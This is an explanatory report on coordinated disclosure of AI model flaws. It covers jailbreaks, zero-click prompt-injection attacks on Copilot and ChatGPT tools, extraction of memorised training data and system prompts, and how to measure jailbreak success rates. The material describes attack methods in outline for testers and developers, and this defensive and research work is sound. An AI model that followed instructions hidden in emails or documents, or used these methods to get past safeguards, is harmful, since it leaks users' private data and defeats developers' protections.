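# Disclosing security flaws in other companies' AI models to developers and governments

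## What counts as a security flaw in an AI model, and where disclosure rules come from

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security weakness in a product so that someone can fix it before an attacker exploits it. Its rules were developed for ordinary software, and researchers, companies and governments are now trying to apply them to AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The rules fit AI models imperfectly because a model's behaviour comes from training on data, so a programmer cannot fix it by correcting a faulty line of code.

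In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research programme MATS, had a way of prompting a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI) that bypassed its protections for many kinds of harmful request. One answer contained step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company could change the model, but its bounty programme excludes findings about model behaviour and directs them to a general safety address. The same method might work on other companies' models, and a government might well want to know about it. A social media post would reach all the companies and governments at once, but it would also reach people who wanted to build the weapon. Barton-Cooper sent partly redacted screenshots to the safety address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that he received only an automated reply.

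Barton-Cooper was the tester here, meaning a person or organisation that finds a flaw in an AI model it did not develop. xAI was the developer, the company that trained the model and can change it or its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure for stopping a model from giving harmful help. Examples include training the model to refuse and monitoring accounts. Many developers also run a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. It is universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests, and narrow if it works for only one sort. How much a jailbreak matters depends largely on its uplift, meaning what it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.

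### Three kinds of finding

Disputes about who should receive a report often start from a disagreement over what the tester has found. Some findings are conventional software vulnerabilities in the application that calls a model, the library that loads it, or the server that holds customers' accounts. Security professionals record these in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The CVE definition covers an exploitable weakness in software, firmware, hardware or a service component that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability (reproduced in Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*). This system can work well for AI products, as it did for a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track tasks. An attacker could read the contents of a private task by prompt injection,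 which means hiding instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them against its user's interest. The record in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* gives the flaw a number and lists exactly which versions it affects, so customers can check whether to upgrade.

In a safeguard failure, by contrast, the model gives help or information that it should withhold. All the software may be running as its programmers intended, and nobody has broken into a server or stolen a password. Safeguard failures include jailbreaks and extraction, which is the use of prompts to make a model reveal information it should keep back, such as passages of its training data.

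Some unwanted behaviour is not a security matter, such as an invented citation, a wrong sum, or a picture generator that draws every nurse as a woman. Some of this does serious harm, but no adversary is exploiting it. Cattell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is nearly worthless, since everyone expects some errors, and even thousands of missed emails may require little more than new training data. But a report that describes an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. On this view, an error becomes a security flaw when an attacker has a repeatable method for causing it.

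Whether a flaw counts as a security flaw depends partly on the product. Prompt injection may be harmless in a chatbot that can only chat, but grave in one that can open its user's email and calendar. Developers also define the categories for their own purposes. OpenAI's (2025) policy on assigning CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and refers reporters to other channels. That is defensible for a software catalogue, but it would be a poor guide to what is dangerous, because it groups jailbreaks, which an attacker can use, with hallucinations, which are mostly an annoyance. StandICT.eu's *Vulnerability disclosure* reproduces the wider definition in the international standard on disclosure, under which a vulnerability is a behaviour or set of conditions that violates a security policy. Read literally, that could include a jailbreak of any model whose developer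 forbids it to help with weapons.

### How software security arrived at coordinated disclosure

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, the oldest institution in this history, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It is the model for what is now called a coordinator, a neutral body that passes a report to all affected companies and manages the timing of disclosure. In its early years, many researchers thought it was far too discreet. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes how submissions to CERT waited for an intermediary and came out as vague advisories, sometimes with information removed. In November 1993, Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list, at first unmoderated, where anybody could post full details of a vulnerability. It became a centre of the "full disclosure" movement.

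The full disclosure movement argued that attackers often had the details already, so secrecy mainly kept them from administrators. USENIX (1999), the computing association, wrote that full disclosure existed to "arm the security-conscious with the knowledge necessary to evaluate risks". It also put pressure on companies that would not otherwise act. In March 1997 the developer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access dump a list of scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw. Years of public embarrassment followed, and by 2002 Bill Gates was calling security the company's highest priority. Opponents replied that full disclosure also armed attackers, and that forcing a company to act this way was close to extortion. Both arguments had merit, and neither secrecy nor immediate publication lasted as the general rule.

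The compromise was to set a deadline for publication. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, allowed for earlier or later dates in special cases, such as active exploitation or an especially serious threat, and presented the rule as a balance between the public's need to know and vendors' need for time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, later made 90 days the best-known deadline. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors set the date, and that many fixes took more than six months while some never came. By July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of the issues the team reported under a 90-day deadline before the time ran out. That figure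 alone cannot show what the same vendors would have done without a deadline, but the researchers' earlier experience is a fair comparison and suggests that fewer issues would have been fixed in that time.

The result was coordinated disclosure, in which people who find a flaw first tell those who can fix it, then publish after a fix or an agreed period. The limited period in which the flaw stays out of public view is called the embargo. People also call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure", a term that CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects as too vague.

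Two international standards describe disclosure practice for vendors. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports of flaws and publishing what to do about them, while ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor investigates and repairs the flaws in between. The current edition of 29147, ISO/IEC (2018), requires only one specific element in a disclosure policy, which is a way to contact the vendor. A timeline and legal terms are optional, so a developer can follow the standard and still leave a tester with no date for publication and no protection from a lawsuit. ISO has marked 29147 for revision, and a third edition of 30111 is in draft.

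### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Most of these rules assume that one can tell whether a flaw is present. A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and give full instructions on the next. Cattell and colleagues observe that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. For that reason, Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that a report state how often the relevant prompts produce the unwanted output. Even a low rate can matter if an attacker can try many times. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 in 200, an attacker who automates a thousand attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

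Repairing a model also differs from patching software, which ordinarily removes a defect that nobody wanted. The developer may have to retrain the model, or retrain a classifier that screens requests to it, and a classifier will block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Suppose a classifier for dangerous chemistry had the error rates that Cattell and colleagues use in a sample statement for a malware detector, one false alarm per thousand harmless items and one miss per ten harmful ones. Out of a million harmless requests it would block a thousand, many of them presumably from chemists and students with good reasons to ask. It would still let through a tenth of the harmful requests. Making the classifier stricter to catch those would block more legitimate users, so it isn't obvious how strict the fix should be.

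Companies and testers also disagree about how hard such fixes are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which it gives as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two claims may be about different things. Blocking a known family of prompts can be quick, while making a model resist prompts nobody has thought of yet is an open research problem.

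Even a successful fix is hard for outsiders to confirm. Most people use a model over the internet and cannot tell which version is answering. Once the developer changes the model, the tester can no longer reproduce the original fault, and a later version may bring it back.

A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on models that other companies trained separately, and the tester may learn this only by trying. Telling one developer may therefore leave several others exposed. A bug in a shared software library can likewise affect hundreds of products, but in that case people know to check the products that use the library.

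Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, it cannot recall them, and anyone who downloaded a copy still has it, flaws included. Old software also stays in use on unpatched machines, but its owners usually want the patch, while someone who keeps an old model because it is easy to jailbreak does not. The developer can warn users and release a better version, and companies that build products on the weights can add their own filters. After that, extending the embargo has little benefit.

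The argument for fixed deadlines is also weaker for AI models because a published jailbreak can be easier to use than a published software bug. Google Project Zero defends publishing unfixed bugs partly by arguing that its reports rarely amount to a working attack. They typically describe only one of the steps an attack requires, and an attacker must do substantial further work. A jailbreak prompt may need no further work, since anyone who has the text can paste it in. Project Zero also publishes the details when a vendor says it will not fix a bug, reasoning that the vendor has in effect called the bug harmless. Doing the same with a jailbreak could be reckless if the developer had merely ruled it out of scope.

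### A separate process for AI flaws, or the old one

In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee concluded that these differences called for a new process, which they named Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. Part of their evidence was that the existing catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE, covered machine learning systems poorly, with two entries by their count. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector in 2019, CERT/CC issued a note, but no CVE entry followed. There was nowhere to report bias and similar faults.

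They proposed to define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. The developer would set out that intent and scope in an extended model card, a document describing the model's purpose and limitations. A tester would submit sample inputs with the outputs that the card rules out, in a form that could be checked automatically and rechecked against later versions. The developer would first confirm that the samples matched the report and then decide whether they violated the card. If it refused the report on any ground, including that the samples were statistically biased, the tester could appeal to an independent panel with access to the developer's confidential data. The panel was meant to give testers a better option than going public, since they can usually do little else when a software vendor rejects a report. It was intended above all for cases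 where only the developer can verify the claim.

The weakness of letting a developer's own model card determine what counts as a flaw is that a developer that promises little will have few flaws. Cattell and colleagues saw this in the sparse card for a model that the French company Mistral meant as a base for other systems. They proposed a "common use" clause that would bring any sufficiently widespread use into scope, whether or not the developer had planned for it, but they did not say how widespread the use must be.

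They planned a pilot for the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. That August, 495 hackers took part in an open-ended bounty on OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), which Cattell and Ghosh co-authored, reports that participants won cash by showing that the model's public documentation needed to change. The event was a serious trial of reporting against a model's documentation, but a weaker trial of independent judgement, because representatives of OLMo's own safety programme made the awards.

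NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the narrower of two arguments for keeping the existing system. It argues that a CVE number should mark a discrete weakness that someone can fix. Susceptibility to jailbreaks, in NVIDIA's view, is a property of the whole class of models, so a number for each model would give defenders nothing they could act on. NVIDIA compares a model to a database that answers any query it receives, where the fault lies with the application that passed on an attacker's query unchecked. It allows a possible exception for models deliberately corrupted in training. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group of the CVE programme took a similar position in October 2025, saying that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves.

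This is a persuasive argument about a catalogue, but someone may still need to hear about a jailbreak. A developer that runs its own chatbot is also the maker of the application, and a particular jailbreak can be the kind of discrete, fixable flaw NVIDIA has in mind, even if the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks is not.

AI flaw disclosure can use the people and practices of software disclosure without adopting all of its definitions. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a website that turns an account of an AI flaw into a standard report and can send it to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts then review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Sending a new kind of report to an existing coordinator seems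 the most practical option available, but it adds work to a system already under strain. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held the same month, participants described rising volumes of AI-generated software reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms.

### What each party wants from a report

Testers want a reporting channel that somebody reads, credit for their findings, and a clear answer about what they may publish and when. They also need protection, since probing for harmful answers generally breaks the developer's terms of use. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal or account action against testers who follow stated rules, gives them that protection. Some testers also want payment through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports under the company's terms.

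The developer wants private notice, enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and time to fix it. Its other interests are less helpful to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company advertising its model's resistance to attack has reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor, and that a written record of a known danger might later help somebody sue the company.

A host is a company that offers another company's model to its own customers, as cloud providers do. Hosts want to hear about flaws early so they can add filters or suspend the service, though they usually cannot retrain the model. This may conflict with the developer's interest. Google Project Zero does not share its reports with affected third parties by default, because it has seen such sharing under embargo lead to leaks and slower patches. A coordinator has to manage this conflict, which requires a report that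 names the systems the tester tried and describes the method well enough for other companies to test their own.

An authority is a government body that may receive a finding, whether it tests, coordinates, regulates or enforces. It wants to know how large the danger is and whether the developer has dealt with it. It may also act on the report itself, so informing an authority may have consequences well beyond a repair. In June 2026, for example, a reported jailbreak led the US government to shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

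Full disclosure was supposed to serve the public's interest, but that interest changes with AI. An administrator who read about a flaw on Bugtraq could secure a machine. Chatbot users have no fix to install, and mostly learn from publication how far to trust the product and how long its developer took to fix the flaw. A misused model might also harm people who don't use it, and their first interest is that the flaw be fixed before the method of exploiting it spreads.

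## Prompts that extract sensitive information, and how to handle what they return

A targeted prompt can extract four kinds of sensitive information from an AI model: passages memorised in training, hidden instructions from a company, private data reached through connected tools, and dangerous knowledge that safeguards should block. Memorised passages and dangerous knowledge come from the model's weights, so usually only the developer can deal with them at the source. Hidden instructions and private data are in the text the model processes while answering. Whoever assembles that text, often a company other than the developer, can remove the sensitive part or block the route by which it leaks. A tester who confuses these cases may report to a company that cannot fix the problem, or may keep a stranger's medical details because they think the model invented them.

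### Memorised training data

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. It can memorize some passages and reproduce them word for word, even though it keeps no copy of the documents. These passages may be anything from a chapter of a novel to somebody's email signature, so the people harmed are authors and private individuals, many of whom have never used the model. The developer can filter the output or train the model to refuse, but to remove a passage properly, the developer would have to delete it from the training data and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for each complaint.

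In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues measured how much training data an outsider could recover. They began with nine open models whose training data anyone can inspect. Each model generated a billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in its training data. About 0.2% to 1.4% of the output matched, depending on the model. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so they compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from the web. Under ordinary prompting, only 0.02% of 50 million tokens matched, which made ChatGPT look much safer than the open models.

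They then found a way of prompting that made ChatGPT abandon its usual chat style, and memorised text appeared about 150 times as often. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. They also checked 15,000 outputs produced by the attack, rather than by ordinary conversation, and found memorised personal details in 16.9%. Memorised text had been rare before the attack because of how the model was trained to answer, not because it had memorised no data. Finding no leak with ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model has nothing to leak.

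The researchers could confirm a passage only if they had a copy to compare it with. They found 150 of 494 outputs by searching the web by hand, but only 70 in their own collection. Neither method could have identified training text that was never public. Everything they did confirm was already on the web somewhere, but I doubt this would reassure the people concerned much, because someone cannot delete a home address from a model as they could delete a web page containing it.

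The researchers found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. Other people independently discovered the same behaviour in early August, and some posted about it, but they didn't realise that the strange text was training data. Nasr and colleagues had also missed this at first. Output that looks like nonsense may therefore contain a real person's details.

That attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried, and its target is now obsolete, but memorisation has persisted. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. In the best single runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%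 after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 also needed a jailbreak, and refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a ranking. Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

Ahmed and colleagues notified all four developers on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The researchers published anyway, which seems reasonable because the leaked text came from novels that anyone can buy. Publishing would be harder to defend if the method had produced medical records.

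Tests that look only for exact copies can also miss many near-exact ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example from an open-weight model in which the measured chance of an exact copy was zero, but the chance of a copy with at most five small differences was 86%. A copy with a changed comma could still reveal a person's address. The paper also reports a higher risk in larger models.

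### Hidden instructions

Companies usually give a model written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. The system prompt sets the model's role and tone, lists the tools it may use and forbids certain topics. The model processes these instructions in the same stream of text as the user's messages and can repeat either. Training a model not to reveal its system prompt helps, but only partly. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of software agents that extract system prompts, concludes that keeping them secret "is not achievable with current technology". Collectors have already put many online. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analyses 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors.

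People disagree about whether a leaked system prompt is a security flaw. Anthropic, which publishes its own system prompts, writes in a post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk, and that it does not intend to prevent this. A company that assumes everyone can read its system prompt has a good reason to put nothing sensitive in it, and its security staff need not spend time on reports of leaks.

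*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) makes the opposite case, describing system prompts as developers' assets. They may contain proprietary know-how, rules for using tools and safety policies, so a leak can help competitors, impersonators of the brand, and attackers who want to get around the policies. The strongest of these reasons for calling the leak a security flaw is that it helps attackers, who have less to guess if they know which tools a model can use. But if the prompt contains only such rules, the company can't do much with the report, because if it rewrites the prompt, somebody will extract the new one.

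The case is different when the prompt contains secrets or customer data. Suppose a hotel chain's booking assistant has a prompt containing the password to the reservations database and the current guest's name and passport number. Anyone who extracts the password may be able to read every booking. If a programming error loads the wrong guest's details, the assistant can reveal them to a stranger. These are flaws in the hotel's application, whichever model it uses. The hotel can revoke the password, keep the new one in software that the model cannot read, and correct the error. Training the model to refuse would leave the password in the prompt. Anthropic publishes its own prompts, but that is no reason to treat this one as public, because the hotel wrote it and never meant to publish it.

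As a rule of thumb, a tester should report a security flaw to the company that wrote the prompt if publishing the whole prompt on the company's website would force it to revoke a key or write to its customers. The report is not urgent if publication would only embarrass the company.

### Private data reached through connected tools

An attacker may be able to steal data through an assistant connected to a mailbox, a file store or the web without having access to the assistant itself. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers an employee's question by retrieving relevant emails, files and chat messages and passing them to a language model. An outsider can add to this material by sending an email.

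Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes a demonstration in which researchers at the firm Aim Security stole data by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the hidden instructions. It put sensitive information into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent that information out when it tried to load the image.

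Microsoft had several defences, including a classifier for prompt injection, a filter for external links and a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The researchers got past each one. Anything that Copilot had retrieved or discussed in the conversation could leak, and Ravia knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent it. The fundamental problem was that Copilot used the employee's access to carry out an outsider's instructions.

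Aim Security reported the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in January 2025, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because the attack would have looked like a broken image to the victim.

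Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but Microsoft hosted the model and controlled what it could read and where its output could go, so Microsoft was the right company to tell. OpenAI could have made the model better at ignoring instructions in emails, but it could not have fixed the flaw in Microsoft's software.

The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, returned to Copilot a year later and announced three more zero-click attacks on it in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) on 3 December 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one again used images, another used documents that Copilot created, and the third used Copilot's ability to run code, which Microsoft had tried to cut off from the network. Cato reported the attacks to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September and the others on 11 and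 15 November, so the last repair took between 87 and 109 days. Cato waited another 18 days to publish and knew of no affected customers.

Cato complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in saying this because it sells AI security products, but other researchers' findings support the claim. The Next Web, a technology news site, groups EchoLeak with two other Copilot leaks, Reprompt and SearchLeak. Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes another, CoSnitch, which the security firm Varonis disclosed in August 2026 after a patch. Microsoft has repeatedly patched individual attacks, but the model still cannot reliably distinguish a document's contents from its user's instructions.

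Other companies' assistants have leaked data in similar ways. In ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research tool send out data from a connected Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* dates the report to June 2025 and the fix to early August. Because the data left from OpenAI's servers, the victim's employer might have found no trace of the leak in its own logs. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), however, Grok was still leaking users' chats in August 2026, although a researcher had given warning in June.

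### Dangerous knowledge behind safeguards

A model trained on chemistry papers and computer code may contain information that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Safeguards mostly leave this information in the model, so a jailbreak can extract it. The model may also produce information that was in none of its training documents, such as the details of an unnoticed flaw in a program. The people harmed would be the victims of an attack that used either kind of information. The developer controls the safeguards, so it is mainly responsible for the repair.

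Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5 show why it can be hard to tell whether a model has leaked dangerous knowledge. The model's classifiers are meant to block requests for ransomware, which has little defensive use. They are also meant to block requests to write working exploits until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust, even though security professionals write exploits legitimately. Searching code for vulnerabilities is less clear-cut. Anthropic wants to allow it where other widely available models could find the same vulnerability, and to block it where they could not. A tester who sees only the answer may not know how much uplift it gives, meaning how much it adds to what those models can already provide.

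Anthropic also blocks some harmless requests for a margin of safety. Getting past a block is therefore evidence of a weakness in the safeguards, but not necessarily of dangerous output. This matters for judging what Amazon's prompts drew from the same model in June 2026.

### Proving a leak with as little data as possible

Testers should stop once they have enough evidence to show that the leak is real. Under the May 2026 version of Anthropic's bug bounty rules, testers must exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it, keep none of the data they collect, and report any data they access by accident. The programme covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, but the same rules are a sensible default for leaks from models.

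How much evidence a tester needs depends on what is leaking. For memorised text, one passage that matches a public source may be enough. For a password in a system prompt, the first few characters and a description of what it appears to open are usually enough. The tester should not try the password, because that would mean entering a system without permission. For dangerous knowledge, the tester can choose the least harmful request that the safeguards normally block, and stop once the answer has clearly begun to give the forbidden help. Nobody should follow a weapon recipe to check whether it works.

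Testers can often avoid touching anyone else's information by planting their own test data. To test for a leak like EchoLeak, a tester can set up two accounts, put a random string in the first account's mailbox, and try to extract it by sending an email from the second. A string of 20 random letters and digits has more than 10³¹ possible values, so if it arrives at the tester's server, the assistant must have leaked it rather than guessed it. "Capture the flag" security competitions use the same idea, with players trying to find a worthless secret. One study of this kind, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), gives its result in its title.

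A tester cannot plant text in a model that has finished training, though passages from public-domain books are a fair substitute. If the model reveals a password planted in the instructions of the tester's own application, that shows the model will repeat its instructions, but not that another company has put a password in them.

A more serious objection to stopping early is that one example shows little about the scale of a leak. Had Nasr and colleagues stopped at the first memorised passage, OpenAI would have learned that ChatGPT could leak, but not that an attacker could collect thousands of passages for a few hundred dollars. When the finding depends on scale, a tester should first contact the developer and, if it answers, ask for permission. The tester should then have a program count the matches and discard the text. Collecting everything and deciding later what to do with it is much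 harder to justify.

### Storing and reporting the output

Testing software often saves every answer automatically, and a backup service may copy the file to several places, so it is better to decide before the test what the software will save. A tester who has to keep a sensitive output should store it in one encrypted file, outside shared folders and automatic backups, and set a date for deleting it. Pasting the output into another chatbot for analysis would give it to another company, which might store it or use it for training.

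Dangerous instructions need the same care as personal data. The prompt that produced them may be more dangerous than the instructions themselves, since it could produce many more, and it makes sense to store the two separately. Advice about storage does not apply to sexual images of children. Making or possessing them is a crime in most countries, usually with no general exemption for research. A tester should therefore not try to elicit them, and should get legal advice immediately if a model produces one unprompted.

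The report should include what kind of information the model returned, roughly how much, when, from which version of the model, who else has seen it, and what copies exist. The developer needs the prompt to reproduce the flaw, but rarely needs another copy of a customer's bank details. If a screenshot is necessary, the tester should delete the sensitive part from the image itself, because a black box drawn over text in a document can sometimes be moved.

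A developer may reasonably receive more detail than the public does. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that allows it to give developers more specific details than it publishes, redact personal information, and withhold details that would mainly help attackers. When Ahmed and colleagues studied memorised books, they released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright in the United States, so readers could judge the quality of the copying without receiving a copyrighted novel.

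### When the output contains a stranger's details

Suppose a freelance tester in the Netherlands runs 500 prompts against a commercial chatbot to look for memorised text. Answer 112 contains a woman's full name, home address and mobile number, and a sentence about her chemotherapy. The tester should stop the program, because the remaining prompts might produce more personal information, and should not ask the chatbot anything else about her.

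The woman described in the output may not exist, but the tester should assume that she does. Nasr and colleagues checked outputs that seemed to contain personal details and confirmed that 85.8% contained real ones. Searching for her name would pass her details to a search engine, and calling the number could frighten someone who is already ill. The developer is better placed to check, because it can search its training data and logs to find out whether the text came from training or from another customer's conversation. If it came from a conversation, other customers' data may still be leaking, so the tester should report the output the same day.

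The tester should say in the first line of the report that the chatbot has disclosed what appears to be a real person's health information, and ask the recipient to forward the report to the company's data protection officer. Otherwise the report may sit in a general inbox with complaints about wrong answers. The tester can describe the health information without repeating it, and give the time, account, model version and prompt so that the developer can find the original answer in its own records. The tester can then delete the local copy and keep a redacted record in case the developer later denies the leak.

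The tester also has legal reasons not to keep the answer. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even reading or storing information about an identifiable person counts as processing it. The exemption for purely personal activities probably does not cover paid testing, so the tester may be a "controller", meaning someone who decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for doing so lawfully. A legitimate interest in reporting the flaw might justify briefly handling the name and address. Handling health information requires an additional justification from a limited list, and a security test may not fit any of them. A controller who keeps the data may also have to inform the woman within a month, subject to exceptions. Deleting the answer promptly avoids most of these difficulties.

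The developer has duties too. If the details came from another customer's conversation, their exposure is probably a personal data breach. The GDPR, as it took effect in 2018, gives a controller 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay. The European Commission proposed a longer deadline in November 2025, so companies should check the current text. Exposure of memorised training data is less clearly a breach, because security may not have failed in the usual sense.

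In the United Kingdom, knowingly keeping personal data without the consent of the controller it came from can be a crime, though defences exist, including acting in the public interest. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state data breach laws mostly impose duties on the organisation that held the data. A tester who works for a company should involve its lawyers at this point, and a freelancer who has obtained someone's medical details would be wise to pay for an hour of legal advice.

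It is usually best to let the developer contact the woman, since it can tell her what happened and whether the leak has stopped. If the developer does not reply and the chatbot keeps revealing her details, the tester can complain to the data protection authority, describing the leak without naming her.

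## Confirming a finding and judging how serious it is

A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak will usually try to reproduce it first. If the attempt fails, the developer may not pursue the report, and Anthropic's software bounty pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The same prompt may work only some of the time, so a tester should establish how often the method works, and on exactly which model, before arguing about how serious it is.

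### Which model answered

The model named on the screen is not always the one that produced the answer. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to notify users when this happens. Before Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were using, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Theَ paper shows a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark.

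A tester who misses the switch may report a jailbreak of one model based on another model's answer. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's jailbreak examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5, while the rest contained only general information that was already public. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion because Anthropic holds the logs. A researcher who had saved the identifier of each request could at least contest it.

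Testing through the developer's programming interface, where possible, helps because the interface usually lets the tester choose a dated version of the model and returns the model's name with each answer. A chatbot app may add hidden instructions, draw on earlier conversations or switch to a new version overnight. The tester should record the version, the time, the system prompt, any connected tools and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). If the flaw appears only in the app, the tester should say so in the report, because something the app adds may be the cause.

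### How often the method works

Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because what a model has already written affects what it writes next. If a method succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes in ten would happen only about 3% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 21% to 40%. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so ten times as many attempts cut it to roughly a third.

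A tester does not always need a hundred attempts. One well-documented success is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. The success rate matters when people disagree about how practical the attack is, and it gives the developer a baseline for judging a fix. But a hundred runs of a dangerous request could leave the tester with thirty sets of dangerous instructions, so it is even more important to choose a mild request and cut the answers short.

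Testers tend to try many wordings and report the best one, which exaggerates the success rate. If a tester tries 100 wordings ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 10%, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will succeed four times or more, making it look at least four times as effective as it is. Testers can correct this by measuring the best wording again on fresh attempts and reporting only those results.

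The report should also give the results for each request separately, because an average can hide a pattern. Suppose a tester tries ten requests ten times each. A method that always works on three of the requests and never on the other seven will succeed 30 times in 100 attempts, and a method that works 30% of the time on every request will succeed about as often. In the first case, an attacker who wants one of those three answers will get it on the first try, and the developer may find what the three requests have in common.

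Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt will break a current model's safeguards. Its November 2026 reports put the chance of getting help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. A developer that monitors its accounts might also ban the attacker well before the fiftieth attempt.

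Another approach is to measure the attacker's costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An official with no background in statistics can understand a price, but the estimate depends on the testers' skill.

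### Whether the answer is correct

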